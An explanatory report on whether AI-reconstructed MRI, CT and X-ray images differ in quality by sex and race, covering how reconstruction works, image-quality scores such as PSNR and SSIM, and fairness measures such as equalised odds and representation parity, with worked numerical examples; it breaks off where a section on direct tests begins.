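# Does the quality of AI-reconstructed medical images differ by sex and race, and how is the difference measured?

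## What is AI image reconstruction, and why might it serve some patients worse?

Image reconstruction is the calculation that turns a scanner's raw measurements into a picture of the body. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) machine records radio signals, and a computed tomography (CT) machine records how much X-ray radiation passes through the patient from many angles. For decades, computers turned these measurements into images using formulas written by engineers. Manufacturers now give part of the job to neural networks, programs that developers train on large collections of earlier scans. The term "AI reconstruction" also covers AI denoising, in which a network cleans up an image that a conventional method has already formed. The aim is to get a clean-looking image from a shorter MRI scan or a CT scan with less radiation.

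The network compensates for missing or noisy measurements with patterns learned from other people's scans. If those people differed from the patient in ways that affect the image, the patient may get a worse image than they did. The scans used for training can be unbalanced by sex and race, so researchers have begun to ask whether reconstruction works equally well for everyone.

### From measurement to image

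An MRI scanner tips the hydrogen nuclei in the body out of line with a radio pulse and records the signal they give off. The signal does not arrive pixel by pixel. Each sample measures how much of one striped pattern, with a particular spacing and direction, the image contains. Broad stripes carry the overall shapes and brightness, and fine stripes carry edges and small details. The grid of all these samples is called k-space, and a standard piece of mathematics, the inverse Fourier transform, converts a completely filled grid into an image. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the relation between body and data as an equation, which with the noise spelled out is

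$$d = A\,m + \text{noise}$$

Here *m* is the true image, *d* is the recorded data, and *A* stands for the physics of the scanner: the Fourier transform, the sensitivity of each receiving coil, and the choice of samples. Reconstruction works backwards from *d* to *m*.

Filling the grid takes time because the scanner collects it line by line, so skipping lines makes the scan faster. The acceleration factor, *R*, is how many times fewer measurements the scanner takes than a full scan needs. At *R* = 4, it collects a quarter of them. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Reconstruction Techniques for Accelerated Brain MRI Scans* (Mandel, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product using a quarter of the lines. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the software. The study kept every line in the central 8% of k-space, where the broad shapes are, and spaced the other lines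 it kept evenly. The scan time for FLAIR, a common type of brain scan, fell from about 4 minutes 10 seconds to 1 minute 30 seconds.

The usual way to reduce the radiation dose in CT is to lower the current in the X-ray tube, which keeps every measurement but makes each one noisier. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and their number varies at random. If a detector counts *N* photons on average, a single count typically differs from *N* by about the square root of *N*. That is 0.3% of the count for 100,000 photons, 1% for 10,000 and 1.8% for 3,000. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) used these three photon counts to simulate progressively lower doses in X-ray images. For CT, *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (Eulig, Ommer and Kachelrieß, 2024) used scans with a simulated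 dose of 25% of the routine level for the head and abdomen and 10% for the chest.

### Why the data do not settle the image

Suppose an image has only two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or any other pair that adds up to 10, and no computation can determine which pair is right from that measurement alone. Accelerated MRI has the same problem on a larger scale. In the simplest case, with a single receiving coil, if the scanner never sampled a certain set of stripes, you could add any amount of those stripes to the image and it would fit the data equally well. Several coils with different sensitivities rule out some of the possible images, but at high acceleration more than one still fits the data.

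Something else has to choose among the candidates, and engineers call it a prior, meaning an assumption about what images usually look like. Çukur and colleagues put the whole task into one line:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \|d - A m\|^2 + \lambda\,\Psi(m)$$

The first term is small when the candidate image agrees with the measurements. The second, Ψ, is small when the candidate looks the way an image should, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. In older methods, experts wrote Ψ by hand. Compressed sensing, for example, favors images that can be described with a few numbers after a suitable transform. Such assumptions are simple and are the same for every patient, and radiologists know what the resulting errors look like.

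A neural network learns its prior from examples. Developers take complete scans, delete most of the lines or add noise, and adjust the network's weights until its output from the damaged scans comes close to the originals. They minimise the average error over the whole training collection, so a patient group that makes up a tenth of the collection has roughly a tenth of the influence on the weights, unless the developers take steps to change that.

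### Three types of reconstructor

Wohlrapp and colleagues compared three common approaches to AI image reconstruction. The U-Net, named for the shape of its diagram, shrinks the image in stages to capture the overall layout, then builds it back up to full size using fine detail carried across from the earlier stages. Developers often train it to minimize squared pixel error. When several images are plausible given the data, the best output by that measure is their average, which tends to look smooth.

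A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. One produces images, and the other learns to distinguish them from real scans. This training makes the texture sharper, but it does not by itself guarantee that the texture matches the patient's tissue.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to good images and having the network predict the noise so that it can be removed. In the version that Çukur and colleagues describe, reconstruction starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. After each step, a correction brings the image closer to the measurements from the patient's scan.

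That correction is called data consistency, and developers can also build it into a U-Net by alternating network layers with steps that restore agreement with the recorded samples. It safeguards only the data that the scanner measured, so whatever the reconstruction fills in for the skipped data depends on the prior.

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), point out in *Hallucinations in medical devices* that no later processing can recover a diagnostic detail that the device failed to measure. What AI supplies in its place is, in their words, "not specific to the person being scanned". They call an error a hallucination when it is plausible enough to pass for anatomy. In one of their examples, a network sharpened a CT image that had a quarter of the original resolution and added two loops of bowel that the patient did not have. The extra loops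 could be identified only by comparing the result with the reference image, which a conventional method had computed from complete data.

A real feature that AI reconstruction removes can be as hard to spot as a false one it adds. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) inserted an artificial lesion into a brain MRI scan and reconstructed it with a conventional method and with a U-Net. The lesion appeared in both images at fourfold acceleration but in neither at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image was so poor that a radiologist would have distrusted it, whereas the U-Net's looked fit for diagnosis. The U-Net's eightfold image also scored better on the usual pixel-error measure than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion.

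### Reconstruction models and diagnostic models

A diagnostic model is a separate kind of AI system that takes a finished image and returns a finding, an estimate of risk or the outline of an organ or tumour. The two kinds of model can fail a group of patients in different ways, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. A diagnostic model may miss pneumonia more often in women even when their X-rays are as clear as men's. A reconstruction model may blur women's scans more, leaving both doctors and diagnostic models to work from the blurred images. Wohlrapp and colleagues ran the two kinds in sequence to see whether reconstruction changes diagnoses. They trained their diagnostic models on the original images so that they could measure the effect of reconstruction separately.

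### How widely hospitals use it

No public register counts AI reconstruction devices directly. Wohlrapp and colleagues put the number of FDA-cleared devices at over 80, citing Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 1,016 authorisations in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*. A device can receive several authorisations as its maker updates it, and Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, reports that the 1,016 authorisations covered 736 distinct devices. Of these, 85.6% analyse data and the rest, a little over a hundred, help to generate it. The latter group includes image enhancement, software that guides scanning, and software that makes synthetic data.

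Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found 1,614 entries on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Of these, 399 were for imaging equipment, including 136 for ultrasound, 103 for CT and 100 for MRI. This count can't replace the "over 80" figure, because AI inside a scanner often does reconstruction or noise reduction but may instead position the patient or take measurements, and because the 399 again include successive versions of the same product. But the 2025 figure now seems too low, since the list as a whole has grown by more than half since Singh and colleagues made their count.

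Patient numbers are harder to find, but GE HealthCare told MedTech Dive that more than 34 million patients had been scanned with one of its MRI products, AIR Recon DL, by October 2024. The review *AI in radiology and interventions* describes deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, as already standard in MRI.

Published testing of commercial AI products for faster MRI is incomplete. In *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025) searched the exhibitor lists of two large radiology congresses and found 14 such products. Four had no peer-reviewed study of clinical performance. The review selected 21 articles on the other ten. Several of these articles mentioned the risk of hallucinated structures, but none analysed it. The products that denoise images or fill in raw data were mostly based on U-Nets.

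### How the filling-in can be unequal

Delfino and colleagues point out that AI methods rely on the assumption that new patients resemble those in the training data. An example with invented numbers shows what can happen when some do not.

Say the scanner measures one quantity in each patient, such as the brightness of a certain tissue. Its true mean is 100 in group A and 110 in group B. The training collection is 90% group A and 10% group B, so its average is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101. A very crude reconstructor blends the patient's own measurement with that average:

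$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{measurement} + (1 - w) \times 101$$

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, measures how much the method relies on the patient's own data. Random noise cancels out over many patients, so a group with true mean μ has a mean error of (1 − *w*) × (101 − μ).

| Weight on the patient's data | Group | True mean | Mean estimate | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.8 | A | 100 | 100.2 | +0.2 |
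| *w* = 0.8 | B | 110 | 108.2 | −1.8 |
| *w* = 0.4 | A | 100 | 100.6 | +0.6 |
| *w* = 0.4 | B | 110 | 104.6 | −5.4 |

Group B's error is nine times group A's at either weight, because 110 is nine times as far from 101 as 100 is. Relying less on the measurement triples both errors. Group B's error grows from one that might be overlooked to one that removes 60% of the group's true difference from the training average (5.4 out of 9). A balanced training collection would have an average of 105, and the errors at *w* = 0.4 would be +3 for group A and −3 for group B. Balancing the collection spreads the error more evenly, but reducing it for both groups takes better measurements.

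With poor data, the lower weight is the right choice on average. Suppose everyone in group A is at exactly 100, everyone in group B is at exactly 110, and the scanner's noise has a standard deviation of about 3.7. Then *w* = 0.4 is the weight that minimizes the squared error over the whole training collection. The typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 3.7 to 2.3 overall, so a single figure for all patients would show an improvement. But the error falls to 1.6 in group A and rises to 5.6 in group B, whose patients would have been better off with the raw measurement.

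The example is simplified, in some ways that make it too pessimistic. A real network looks at the whole scan instead of mixing in one fixed average, so if the scan resembles those of group B patients in the training data, it can fill the gap with patterns from them. If the training set is large enough, a tenth of it may be plenty to learn from. The weight given to the prior also varies. In accelerated MRI, the method can rely heavily on the samples the scanner took but has only the prior for many of those it skipped, and the prior's influence also depends on what is being scanned. Im, Halliburton and colleagues (2024), in *Patient-derived PixelPrint phantoms for evaluating clinical imaging performance*, tested a commercial CT reconstructor on a 3D-printed copy of a patient's lung because the sharpness and noise that such algorithms produce depend on the object, so simple geometric test objects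 do not show how they will perform on people.

The formula also contains no group label. A patient from group A whose true value was 110 would have the same error as a typical patient from group B. The error depends on distance from the training average, so sex or race matters only to the extent that it is associated with something that changes the image. The example assumes a ten-point difference between the groups. Only measurement can show whether women and men, or people of different races, differ enough in a given scan to produce a visible gap. The example also assumes equally good data for both groups, which real scans may not provide, because a larger body absorbs more X-rays and so leaves a noisier signal at the same dose.

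FDA researchers found that a CT denoiser trained on adult scans gave less benefit for children than for adults when they tested it on objects the size of smaller patients. In adult images it cut the noise (measured as a standard deviation) by 60% with little loss of sharpness, according to *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Denoising*. The FDA's *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction and Denoising Techniques* reports that the benefit shrank in younger and smaller patients, to the point of no change in image quality. The researchers traced much of the drop to the field of view, the width of the region the image covers. Scans of children use a narrower one, which gives the noise a different texture from the one in the training images. Gaps appeared even in uniform test objects that differed only in size, so unusual anatomy was not needed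 to produce them. The same could in principle happen between women and men wherever a difference in average body size leads to different scan settings, but the FDA work compared patients only by age and size.

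## How is image quality scored, and how does a score become a measure of fairness?

To test whether reconstruction works equally well for women and men, researchers need a score for the quality of each image and a rule for comparing scores between groups. They usually compute the score by degrading a complete scan, reconstructing an image from it and comparing that image with the reference image from the full data. The result depends on both the score and the rule, because some scores show a gap between groups whose images are equally good, and the same images can meet one definition of fairness but not another.

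### PSNR

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is based on the mean squared error (MSE) over all *N* pixels. If *m* is the reference image and *m\** the reconstruction, then

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(m^*_i - m_i)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\,\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

*L* is the peak brightness, and PSNR is measured in decibels (dB). If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the MSE is 0.001, the PSNR is 30 dB. Halving the MSE adds 3 dB, and cutting it to a tenth adds 10 dB.

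Researchers define the peak differently. *Morphology-Aware Implicit Super-Resolution Network for Pathological Images* (2026) uses the top of the allowed brightness range. Marchetto, Eichhorn and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation*, use the brightest pixel of the reference image, and *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) uses the brightest point of the whole 3D scan. The choice matters when comparing groups. Suppose two patients' images have identical errors, but one contains a small spot 20% brighter than anything in the other. If *L* is the brightest pixel, the image with the brighter spot has a PSNR 1.6 dB higher (20 × log₁₀(1.2) ≈ 1.6). *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* (2020) also notes that scores computed slice by slice differ from scores computed on the whole volume.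 For reasons like these, Marchetto and colleagues advise against comparing values between studies unless the code and dataset are identical.

### SSIM and LPIPS

PSNR treats every pixel separately. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images instead. For each patch it uses the mean brightness (μ in the reference, μ\* in the reconstruction), the variance (σ² and σ\*²), and the covariance, which is large when the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places:

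$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu^* + C_1)\,(2\,\text{cov} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu^{*2} + C_1)\,(\sigma^2 + \sigma^{*2} + C_2)}$$

An image's score is the average over all its patches, and identical images score 1. *C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants, proportional to *L*², that keep the division stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. Suppose a network gets a patch's mean right and puts the texture in the right places, but at half the true contrast. Then σ\* is σ/2, the covariance is σ²/2, and the patch scores 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, ignoring the constants.

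SSIM can be very low where the reference contains only noise. If the reconstruction is black there, μ\*, σ\* and the covariance are all zero, and the patch score falls to almost zero unless the noise is very faint. This happened in the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a competition in accelerated MRI whose reference images had noisy backgrounds. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report that one team set the air around the head to nearly zero, which lowered its SSIM by about 0.3 even though the change had no clinical relevance. A competitor in the previous year's challenge had built a separate model to add the noise back.

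Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network trained to classify ordinary photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ. A score of zero means the images are identical, and higher scores are worse. *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) reports that LPIPS matches human judgement of photographs better than many other scores, though this does not guarantee that it works for scans. LPIPS adds sensitivity to texture. PSNR and SSIM drop when a reconstruction puts detail in the wrong place, while according to *Data and Physics driven Deep Learning Models for Fast MRI Reconstruction* (2024), LPIPS responds more to whether the detail looks convincing.

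PSNR and LPIPS can rank methods in opposite orders. On X-rays with a simulated count of 10,000 photons, Wohlrapp and colleagues found that the U-Net had the best PSNR of their three reconstructors (30.5 dB) and the worst LPIPS (0.19). The GAN had a lower PSNR (28.6 dB) and the best LPIPS (0.11). A blurred average keeps pixel error low but scores poorly on LPIPS, which uses a neural network sensitive to texture. A gap between women and men could likewise appear in one score but not the other, so a study that reports a single score has tested only one kind of error.

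### How closely the scores follow a radiologist's judgement

When one image is clearly better than another, the usual scores tend to match radiologists' judgments. In the fastMRI challenge, six radiologists ranked the finalists' images by how well they showed the disease or injury. In 16 of 18 cases, the image with the highest SSIM also got the best rank. Marchetto and colleagues found that image scores correlated strongly with expert ratings for brain scans of healthy volunteers who had moved their heads on purpose.

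The agreement weakens when images are close in quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, Muckley and colleagues measured the six radiologists' agreement with one another at 0.78 in the part of the contest where the teams' SSIM scores were well apart, but at 0.46 and 0.39 in the two parts where second and third place were almost tied. *Accelerated MRI with Un-trained Neural Networks* cites a less favourable study, by Mason and colleagues, in which PSNR and SSIM were among the scores that matched five radiologists' ratings least well.

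A worse problem is that scores can miss small errors in important places. Some fastMRI entries contained false blood vessels or turned an abnormality into a normal-looking fold of the brain, yet these images still had high SSIM. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated that erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the volume of a cube with 4.6 mm sides, would lower PSNR by only about 0.03 dB under their model of the errors. The scan contains so many other pixels that the missing stroke raises the mean squared error by only 0.7%. This calculation shows how PSNR responds to a missing stroke, but it doesn't estimate how often networks erase strokes. Of the 263 studies that Mai and colleagues reviewed, they could identify only 18 that recorded both a score of this kind and a reader's assessment on the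 same data, a count they treat as a minimum.

For a comparison between groups, this means that equal PSNR in women and men can't rule out that one group loses more lesions.

### How the frame can create a gap

Scores can also differ when the images are equally accurate. Suppose two patients' heads are scanned in frames of the same size, and one head fills 40% of the frame while the other fills 36%. The network reconstructs both with an MSE of 0.001 inside the head and reproduces the empty air around it perfectly.

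| | Share of frame | MSE inside head | MSE over whole frame | PSNR over whole frame | PSNR inside head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger head | 40% | 0.001 | 0.00040 | 33.98 dB | 30.00 dB |
| Smaller head | 36% | 0.001 | 0.00036 | 34.44 dB | 30.00 dB |

The smaller head's PSNR is 0.46 dB higher (10 × log₁₀(0.40/0.36)) because more of its frame is air, which contributes no error. This difference is about fifteen times the drop in PSNR from erasing the stroke in the calculation by Mai and colleagues.

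The example matters because head size differs by sex. In *Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Du, Xue and colleagues (2023) found that the women in their dataset tended to have a smaller volume inside the skull than the men (the paper uses "gender" for recorded sex). Women's images also scored higher, as the arithmetic here would predict. Du and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to depend on such anatomical differences, but scoring the whole frame could produce a gap in the same direction even if the network treated everyone identically.

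SSIM has the same weakness because it is also an average over the frame. If patches in the head score 0.80 and patches in the air score 1, the larger head gets 0.920 and the smaller 0.928. If background noise lowers the score of the air patches to 0.50, the larger head scores higher, with 0.620 against 0.608. So even the direction of a gap may depend on how a network handles empty air.

Researchers can remove this effect with a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the head or brain so that the score is computed only there. Both patients in the table then score 30 dB. *NexOP* (2026), which presents a method for MRI at low magnetic field, creates the mask automatically by selecting pixels above a brightness threshold and then filling the holes. Marchetto and colleagues studied brain scans in which the background covered more than 60% of the image, and found that the scores agreed much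 less well with expert ratings without a mask. They expect masking to matter less for the heart or abdomen, where the body fills more of the frame. When Muckley and colleagues recomputed the fastMRI scores with a mask, the team with the black backgrounds improved markedly, and a different team would have reached the final in one part of the contest.

Scores computed inside a mask can still depend on head size. Suppose that all the errors lie along the edge of the head, where brightness changes sharply. A smaller head of the same shape has less edge in total but more relative to its area. If two such heads have areas in the ratio 36 to 40, the smaller would score 0.23 dB higher over the whole frame and 0.23 dB lower inside the mask. The mask can also be wrong, for example if a brightness threshold cuts off dark tissue in some patients. Reporting scores with and without a mask, alongside head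 size, would show how much of a gap depends on the framing.

### Equal average scores and equalised odds

The simplest definition of fair reconstruction requires the same average score in every group. For a score *S* and a protected attribute *A*, such as sex, with groups *a* and *b*:

$$E[\,S(m^*, m) \mid A = a\,] = E[\,S(m^*, m) \mid A = b\,]$$

Studies can compute this directly, but anything that distorts the score also distorts the comparison. The average can also hide patients with very poor images. If group A has two patients at 30 dB, and group B has one at 40 dB and one at 20 dB, both groups average 30 dB. But the mean squared error is 0.001 in group A and about 0.005 in group B, five times as high. Decibels are logarithmic, so the excellent image offsets the bad one in the average. A developer could also meet the definition without helping anyone, by making the better group's images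 worse.

Du and colleagues proposed a stricter-looking definition, adapted from equalised odds, a standard rule for diagnostic models and other classifiers. Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same true condition *Y*, the chance of a positive prediction *Ŷ* is the same in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0,\, Y = y) = P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1,\, Y = y), \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

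In their version for reconstruction, the reference image takes the place of the true condition, and the output of the network *f* takes the place of the prediction. Written with *d* for the incomplete data, it is

$$E[\,f(d) \mid m,\, A = 0\,] = E[\,f(d) \mid m,\, A = 1\,] \qquad \text{for every reference image } m$$

The stated aim is consistent image quality whatever the patient's demographic characteristics. The equation does not express that aim, because it compares the two groups' average reconstructions with each other and does not measure the error of either against the reference images. A network that returned the same uniform grey image for every patient would satisfy the equation exactly, even if that image were closer to one group's reference images than to the other's. A network that made one group's images slightly too bright and the other's too dark by the same amount would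 violate it, although both groups had the same squared error.

Simulations pose a further difficulty because researchers usually compute the incomplete data from the reference image. If the procedure ignores sex, two patients with the same reference image have the same probability of producing any given input. Any network that does not receive the patient's sex as an extra input then has the same average output for both patients, so it satisfies the equation automatically.

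To match the stated aim, the equation would need to average an error or quality score. If it also dropped the condition on *m*, it would again be the rule of equal average scores. Du and colleagues tested that rule by comparing SSIM and PSNR between groups, so the problem with the equation does not affect their measurements.

### Does the output belong to the right group?

Another set of definitions comes from research on photographs. PULSE, a program that turns blurred pictures of faces into sharp ones, had converted a low-resolution photo of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) set out to measure this kind of failure, where a photo of a person from one group is turned into an image of someone from another. They proposed several rules for the groups *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on.

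Representation demographic parity (RDP) requires the same success rate in each group:

$$P(m^* \in c_i \mid m \in c_i) = P(m^* \in c_j \mid m \in c_j) \qquad \text{for all } i, j$$

Proportional representation (PR) requires the outputs as a whole to have the same make-up as the inputs:

$$P(m^* \in c_i) = P(m \in c_i) \qquad \text{for all } i$$

Conditional proportional representation (CPR) requires this separately for every possible set of measured data:

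$$P(m^* \in c_i \mid d) = P(m \in c_i \mid d) \qquad \text{for all } i, d$$

Their example with cats and dogs shows why ordinary methods fail. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that the picture is so blurred that even the most cat-like measurement is only twice as probable for a cat as for a dog. The chance that the animal is a dog is then at least 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 2), or two thirds, so a program that always picks the more probable answer will reconstruct every cat as a dog.

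Posterior sampling avoids this by drawing an image at random according to its correct probability given the data, *p*(*m* | *d*), instead of picking the most probable one. If images of dogs together have two thirds of the probability, the output is a dog two thirds of the time, as CPR requires. The same holds for any other way of grouping the images, and the method works without group labels. Jalal and colleagues proved that no other method satisfies CPR for every possible grouping. Averaging over all measurements shows that posterior sampling also satisfies PR.

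It does not generally satisfy RDP. With two groups, PR means that as many cats become dogs as dogs become cats. If there are 20 cats and 80 dogs, and ten errors in each direction, half the cats come out wrong but only an eighth of the dogs. The two rates can be equal only if there are no errors or the groups are the same size. Jalal and colleagues saw this pattern in an experiment with 125 cats and 500 dogs, sharpened from pictures of 8 × 8 pixels:

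| Method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) |

Posterior sampling made a similar number of errors on cats and dogs, but an individual cat was almost five times as likely as a dog to be reconstructed incorrectly. Patients have more reason to care about their own chance of an incorrect reconstruction than about the overall make-up of the outputs, so for medical purposes RDP seems closer to what people mean by equal treatment.

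But RDP depends on how people are grouped, which makes it awkward to use for race. Suppose a method satisfies RDP for White, South Asian and East Asian people, but sometimes reconstructs a South Asian face as an East Asian one. If the two Asian groups are merged, those errors count as successes, so the success rate for Asian people rises above the rate for White people. The method no longer satisfies RDP, although its images have not changed. Jalal and colleagues proved that no method can satisfy RDP under both groupings as long as the data cannot perfectly separate the two subgroups.

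RDP also ignores where the errors go. Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods*, give an example in which every group has a success rate of 50%, but all the failures from the other groups turn into members of group 1. With four groups of equal size, half of all outputs then belong to group 1. They turned the rule into a measurable gap by dividing each success rate *r* by the sum of the rates over all *k* groups and taking the largest departure from an equal share:

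$$\Delta_{\text{RDP}} = \max_j \left| \frac{r_j}{\sum_l r_l} - \frac{1}{k} \right|$$

They calculated a similar gap for PR. They tested five methods on face photographs with race labels and found that none was statistically fair. One diffusion method had the largest RDP gap of the five when trained on a racially unbalanced collection and the smallest when trained on a balanced one. In theory, posterior sampling also depends on its training data, because its guarantee holds only if the model has learned the true distribution of the people it will be used on. The diffusion reconstructors used for scans at best approximate posterior sampling.

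Jalal and colleagues tested their definitions of fairness on pictures of faces, handwritten digits, cats and dogs, not on medical scans. The definitions are hard to apply to scans because someone would have to decide what makes a brain scan a woman's scan, and an image could pass that test with a tumour missing. Jalal and colleagues also acknowledge that a method could satisfy every one of their definitions while giving a minority poor-quality images.

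### Comparing whole collections of images

*Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli, 2024) bases a counterexample on that weakness. In it, the blurred picture always shows whether the animal is a cat or a dog. For cats, the program produces varied, high-quality pictures of cats. For dogs, it returns the same dog picture every time. The program satisfies RDP, PR and CPR because every output belongs to the right species, even though it is useless for dogs.

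Their alternative, the Group Perceptual Index (GPI), compares the full range of a group's true images with the full range of its reconstructions:

$$\text{GPI}(a) = D\big(\,p(m \mid A = a),\; p(m^* \mid A = a)\,\big)$$

*D* is a statistical distance between two distributions and is zero if they are identical. A method has perfect perceptual fairness if the GPI is the same for all groups. The program in the counterexample fails this test because its single dog is far from the variety of real dogs.

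All their experiments used faces, and they created synthetic groups by using an image-editing model to make portraits look young or old, and Asian or non-Asian. Most of the restoration methods they tested had similar RDP success rates for old Asian and old non-Asian faces, but a worse GPI for the old Asian ones. Looking at age and ethnicity separately explained the difference, because the methods preserved apparent age equally well in both groups but preserved ethnicity less well in the Asian group. The combined success rate had hidden this.

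Some of their theorems limit what any method can achieve. If blurring or missing data makes two groups' images overlap more than their true images do, the groups' GPIs can't both be zero. When one group makes up more than half of the population and a method's outputs as a whole perfectly match the true distribution, the groups' GPIs (measured by one standard distance) can be equal only if they are all zero.

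The index has a serious gap for medical use because it compares collections of images and does not check that each patient gets their own image back. Ohayon and colleagues note that a method can reach a perfect GPI of zero for a group by ignoring the input and drawing a random realistic image from that group. If the scan data revealed each patient's sex, a method could give every patient a brain image from someone else of the same sex, and the indices for women and men would both be zero. Two groups may also have equal indices that are both poor. The calculation needs many images and a network to extract features from them, and in the experiments with faces it worked well only when that network had learned to recognise the attributes in question. The index could supplement, but not replace, a comparison with each patient's own reference image.

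### Measuring the diagnosis

Doctors use scans to make decisions, so another approach is to feed the reconstructions to a diagnostic model and compare its errors between groups. The basic quantities are the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of people without it whom the model flags by mistake. Here is an invented example:

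| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Men | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Men minus women | +0.06 | −0.05 |

Among people with the disease, the model misses 200 of 1,000 women and 140 of 1,000 men. Among people without it, the model raises a false alarm for 150 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men.

Equality of opportunity looks only at people who have the disease, and the gap is the difference in TPR, here 0.06. It would stay at 0.06 however many false alarms women received. The equalised odds difference (EODD) covers both kinds of error, but Wohlrapp and colleagues give it more than one formula. The main text of their paper takes the largest difference:

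$$\text{EODD}_{\max} = \max\big(\,|\Delta\text{TPR}|,\; |\Delta\text{FPR}|\,\big) = \max(0.06,\, 0.05) = 0.06$$

The appendix adds the two:

$$\text{EODD}_{\text{sum}} = |\Delta\text{TPR}| + |\Delta\text{FPR}| = 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11$$

With more than two groups, both versions use the pair of groups with the largest difference. The sum is between one and two times the maximum, so a reader who doesn't know which formula was used could misjudge the gap by up to a factor of two. The main text treats a change of 0.05 as a five-point difference in sensitivity or specificity, which fits the maximum. With the sum, 0.05 could mean two differences of 2.5 points each. In this report, EODD means the maximum.

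For two groups, the appendix also writes the sum without absolute values, in a proof supporting one of the paper's methods for reducing bias. With the table's figures, this signed sum is 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.01, which looks like near-perfect fairness even though the model is worse for women on both counts. If women's FPR were 0.05 instead of 0.15, the sum would rise to 0.11, although women would then have fewer false alarms to partly offset the more frequent missed disease. The signed sum is therefore smaller in the more concerning case, where the model is worse for women on both counts.

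Every version of EODD depends on the threshold above which the model's output counts as positive. Wohlrapp and colleagues chose one that made sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (one minus the FPR) about equal on a separate part of the data. If a model ranks patients equally well within each sex but gives women systematically lower outputs, a shared threshold will miss more disease in women, but comparing AUROC between the sexes won't reveal this because it is the same for both.

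For models that outline an organ or tumour, the starting point is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. Wohlrapp and colleagues report the gap as a difference and as a ratio of errors, the skewed error ratio (SER):

$$\Delta\text{Dice} = \max_{i,j} |\,\text{Dice}_i - \text{Dice}_j\,| \qquad\qquad \text{SER} = \frac{\max_i\,(1 - \text{Dice}_i)}{\min_j\,(1 - \text{Dice}_j)}$$

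A ratio of 1 means equal error. If one group has a Dice score of 0.97 and the other 0.94, the difference is 0.03 and the ratio of their errors (1 minus Dice) is 0.06/0.03 = 2. With scores of 0.72 and 0.69, the difference is again 0.03, but the ratio is only 0.31/0.28, about 1.1. The ratio makes small gaps look large when a model is very accurate, and the difference doesn't show how large the gap is relative to the model's usual error.

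The Dice score also depends on size, much as whole-frame PSNR does. If a model misses 10 pixels of a 100-pixel tumour and gets the rest right, the score is 180/190, or 0.95. Missing 10 pixels of a 50-pixel tumour gives 80/90, or 0.89. A group with smaller organs or tumours can therefore have lower scores for the same number of mislabelled pixels.

To isolate the effect of reconstruction, researchers must subtract the gap that the diagnostic model already shows on the original images. Wohlrapp and colleagues mostly express the change as a percentage of that original gap, which makes the same change look larger when the original gap is small. A rise of 0.01 is 50% of a gap of 0.02 but only 6% of a gap of 0.17. Of these measures, only the signed sum shows which group is worse off. For example, if reconstruction turned a TPR gap of 0.06 against women into one of 0.06 against men and left the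 FPRs unchanged, the EODD would stay the same.

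## What do direct tests of MRI, ultrasound and X-ray reconstruction show?

Few researchers have scored AI reconstructions separately for different groups of patients. The systematic review *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (2024) lists many fairness tests of diagnostic models for the brain, breast, heart and skin, but only one study of reconstruction. In 2026, Wohlrapp and colleagues still described the literature as limited and named two studies, one of brain MRI and one of breast ultrasound. This section relies mostly on the brain MRI study, which compared women with men and published the numbers. Other researchers have compared patients by breast density, breast thickness or body weight. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about sex and race, because they test traits that differ on average between the sexes and between racial groups.

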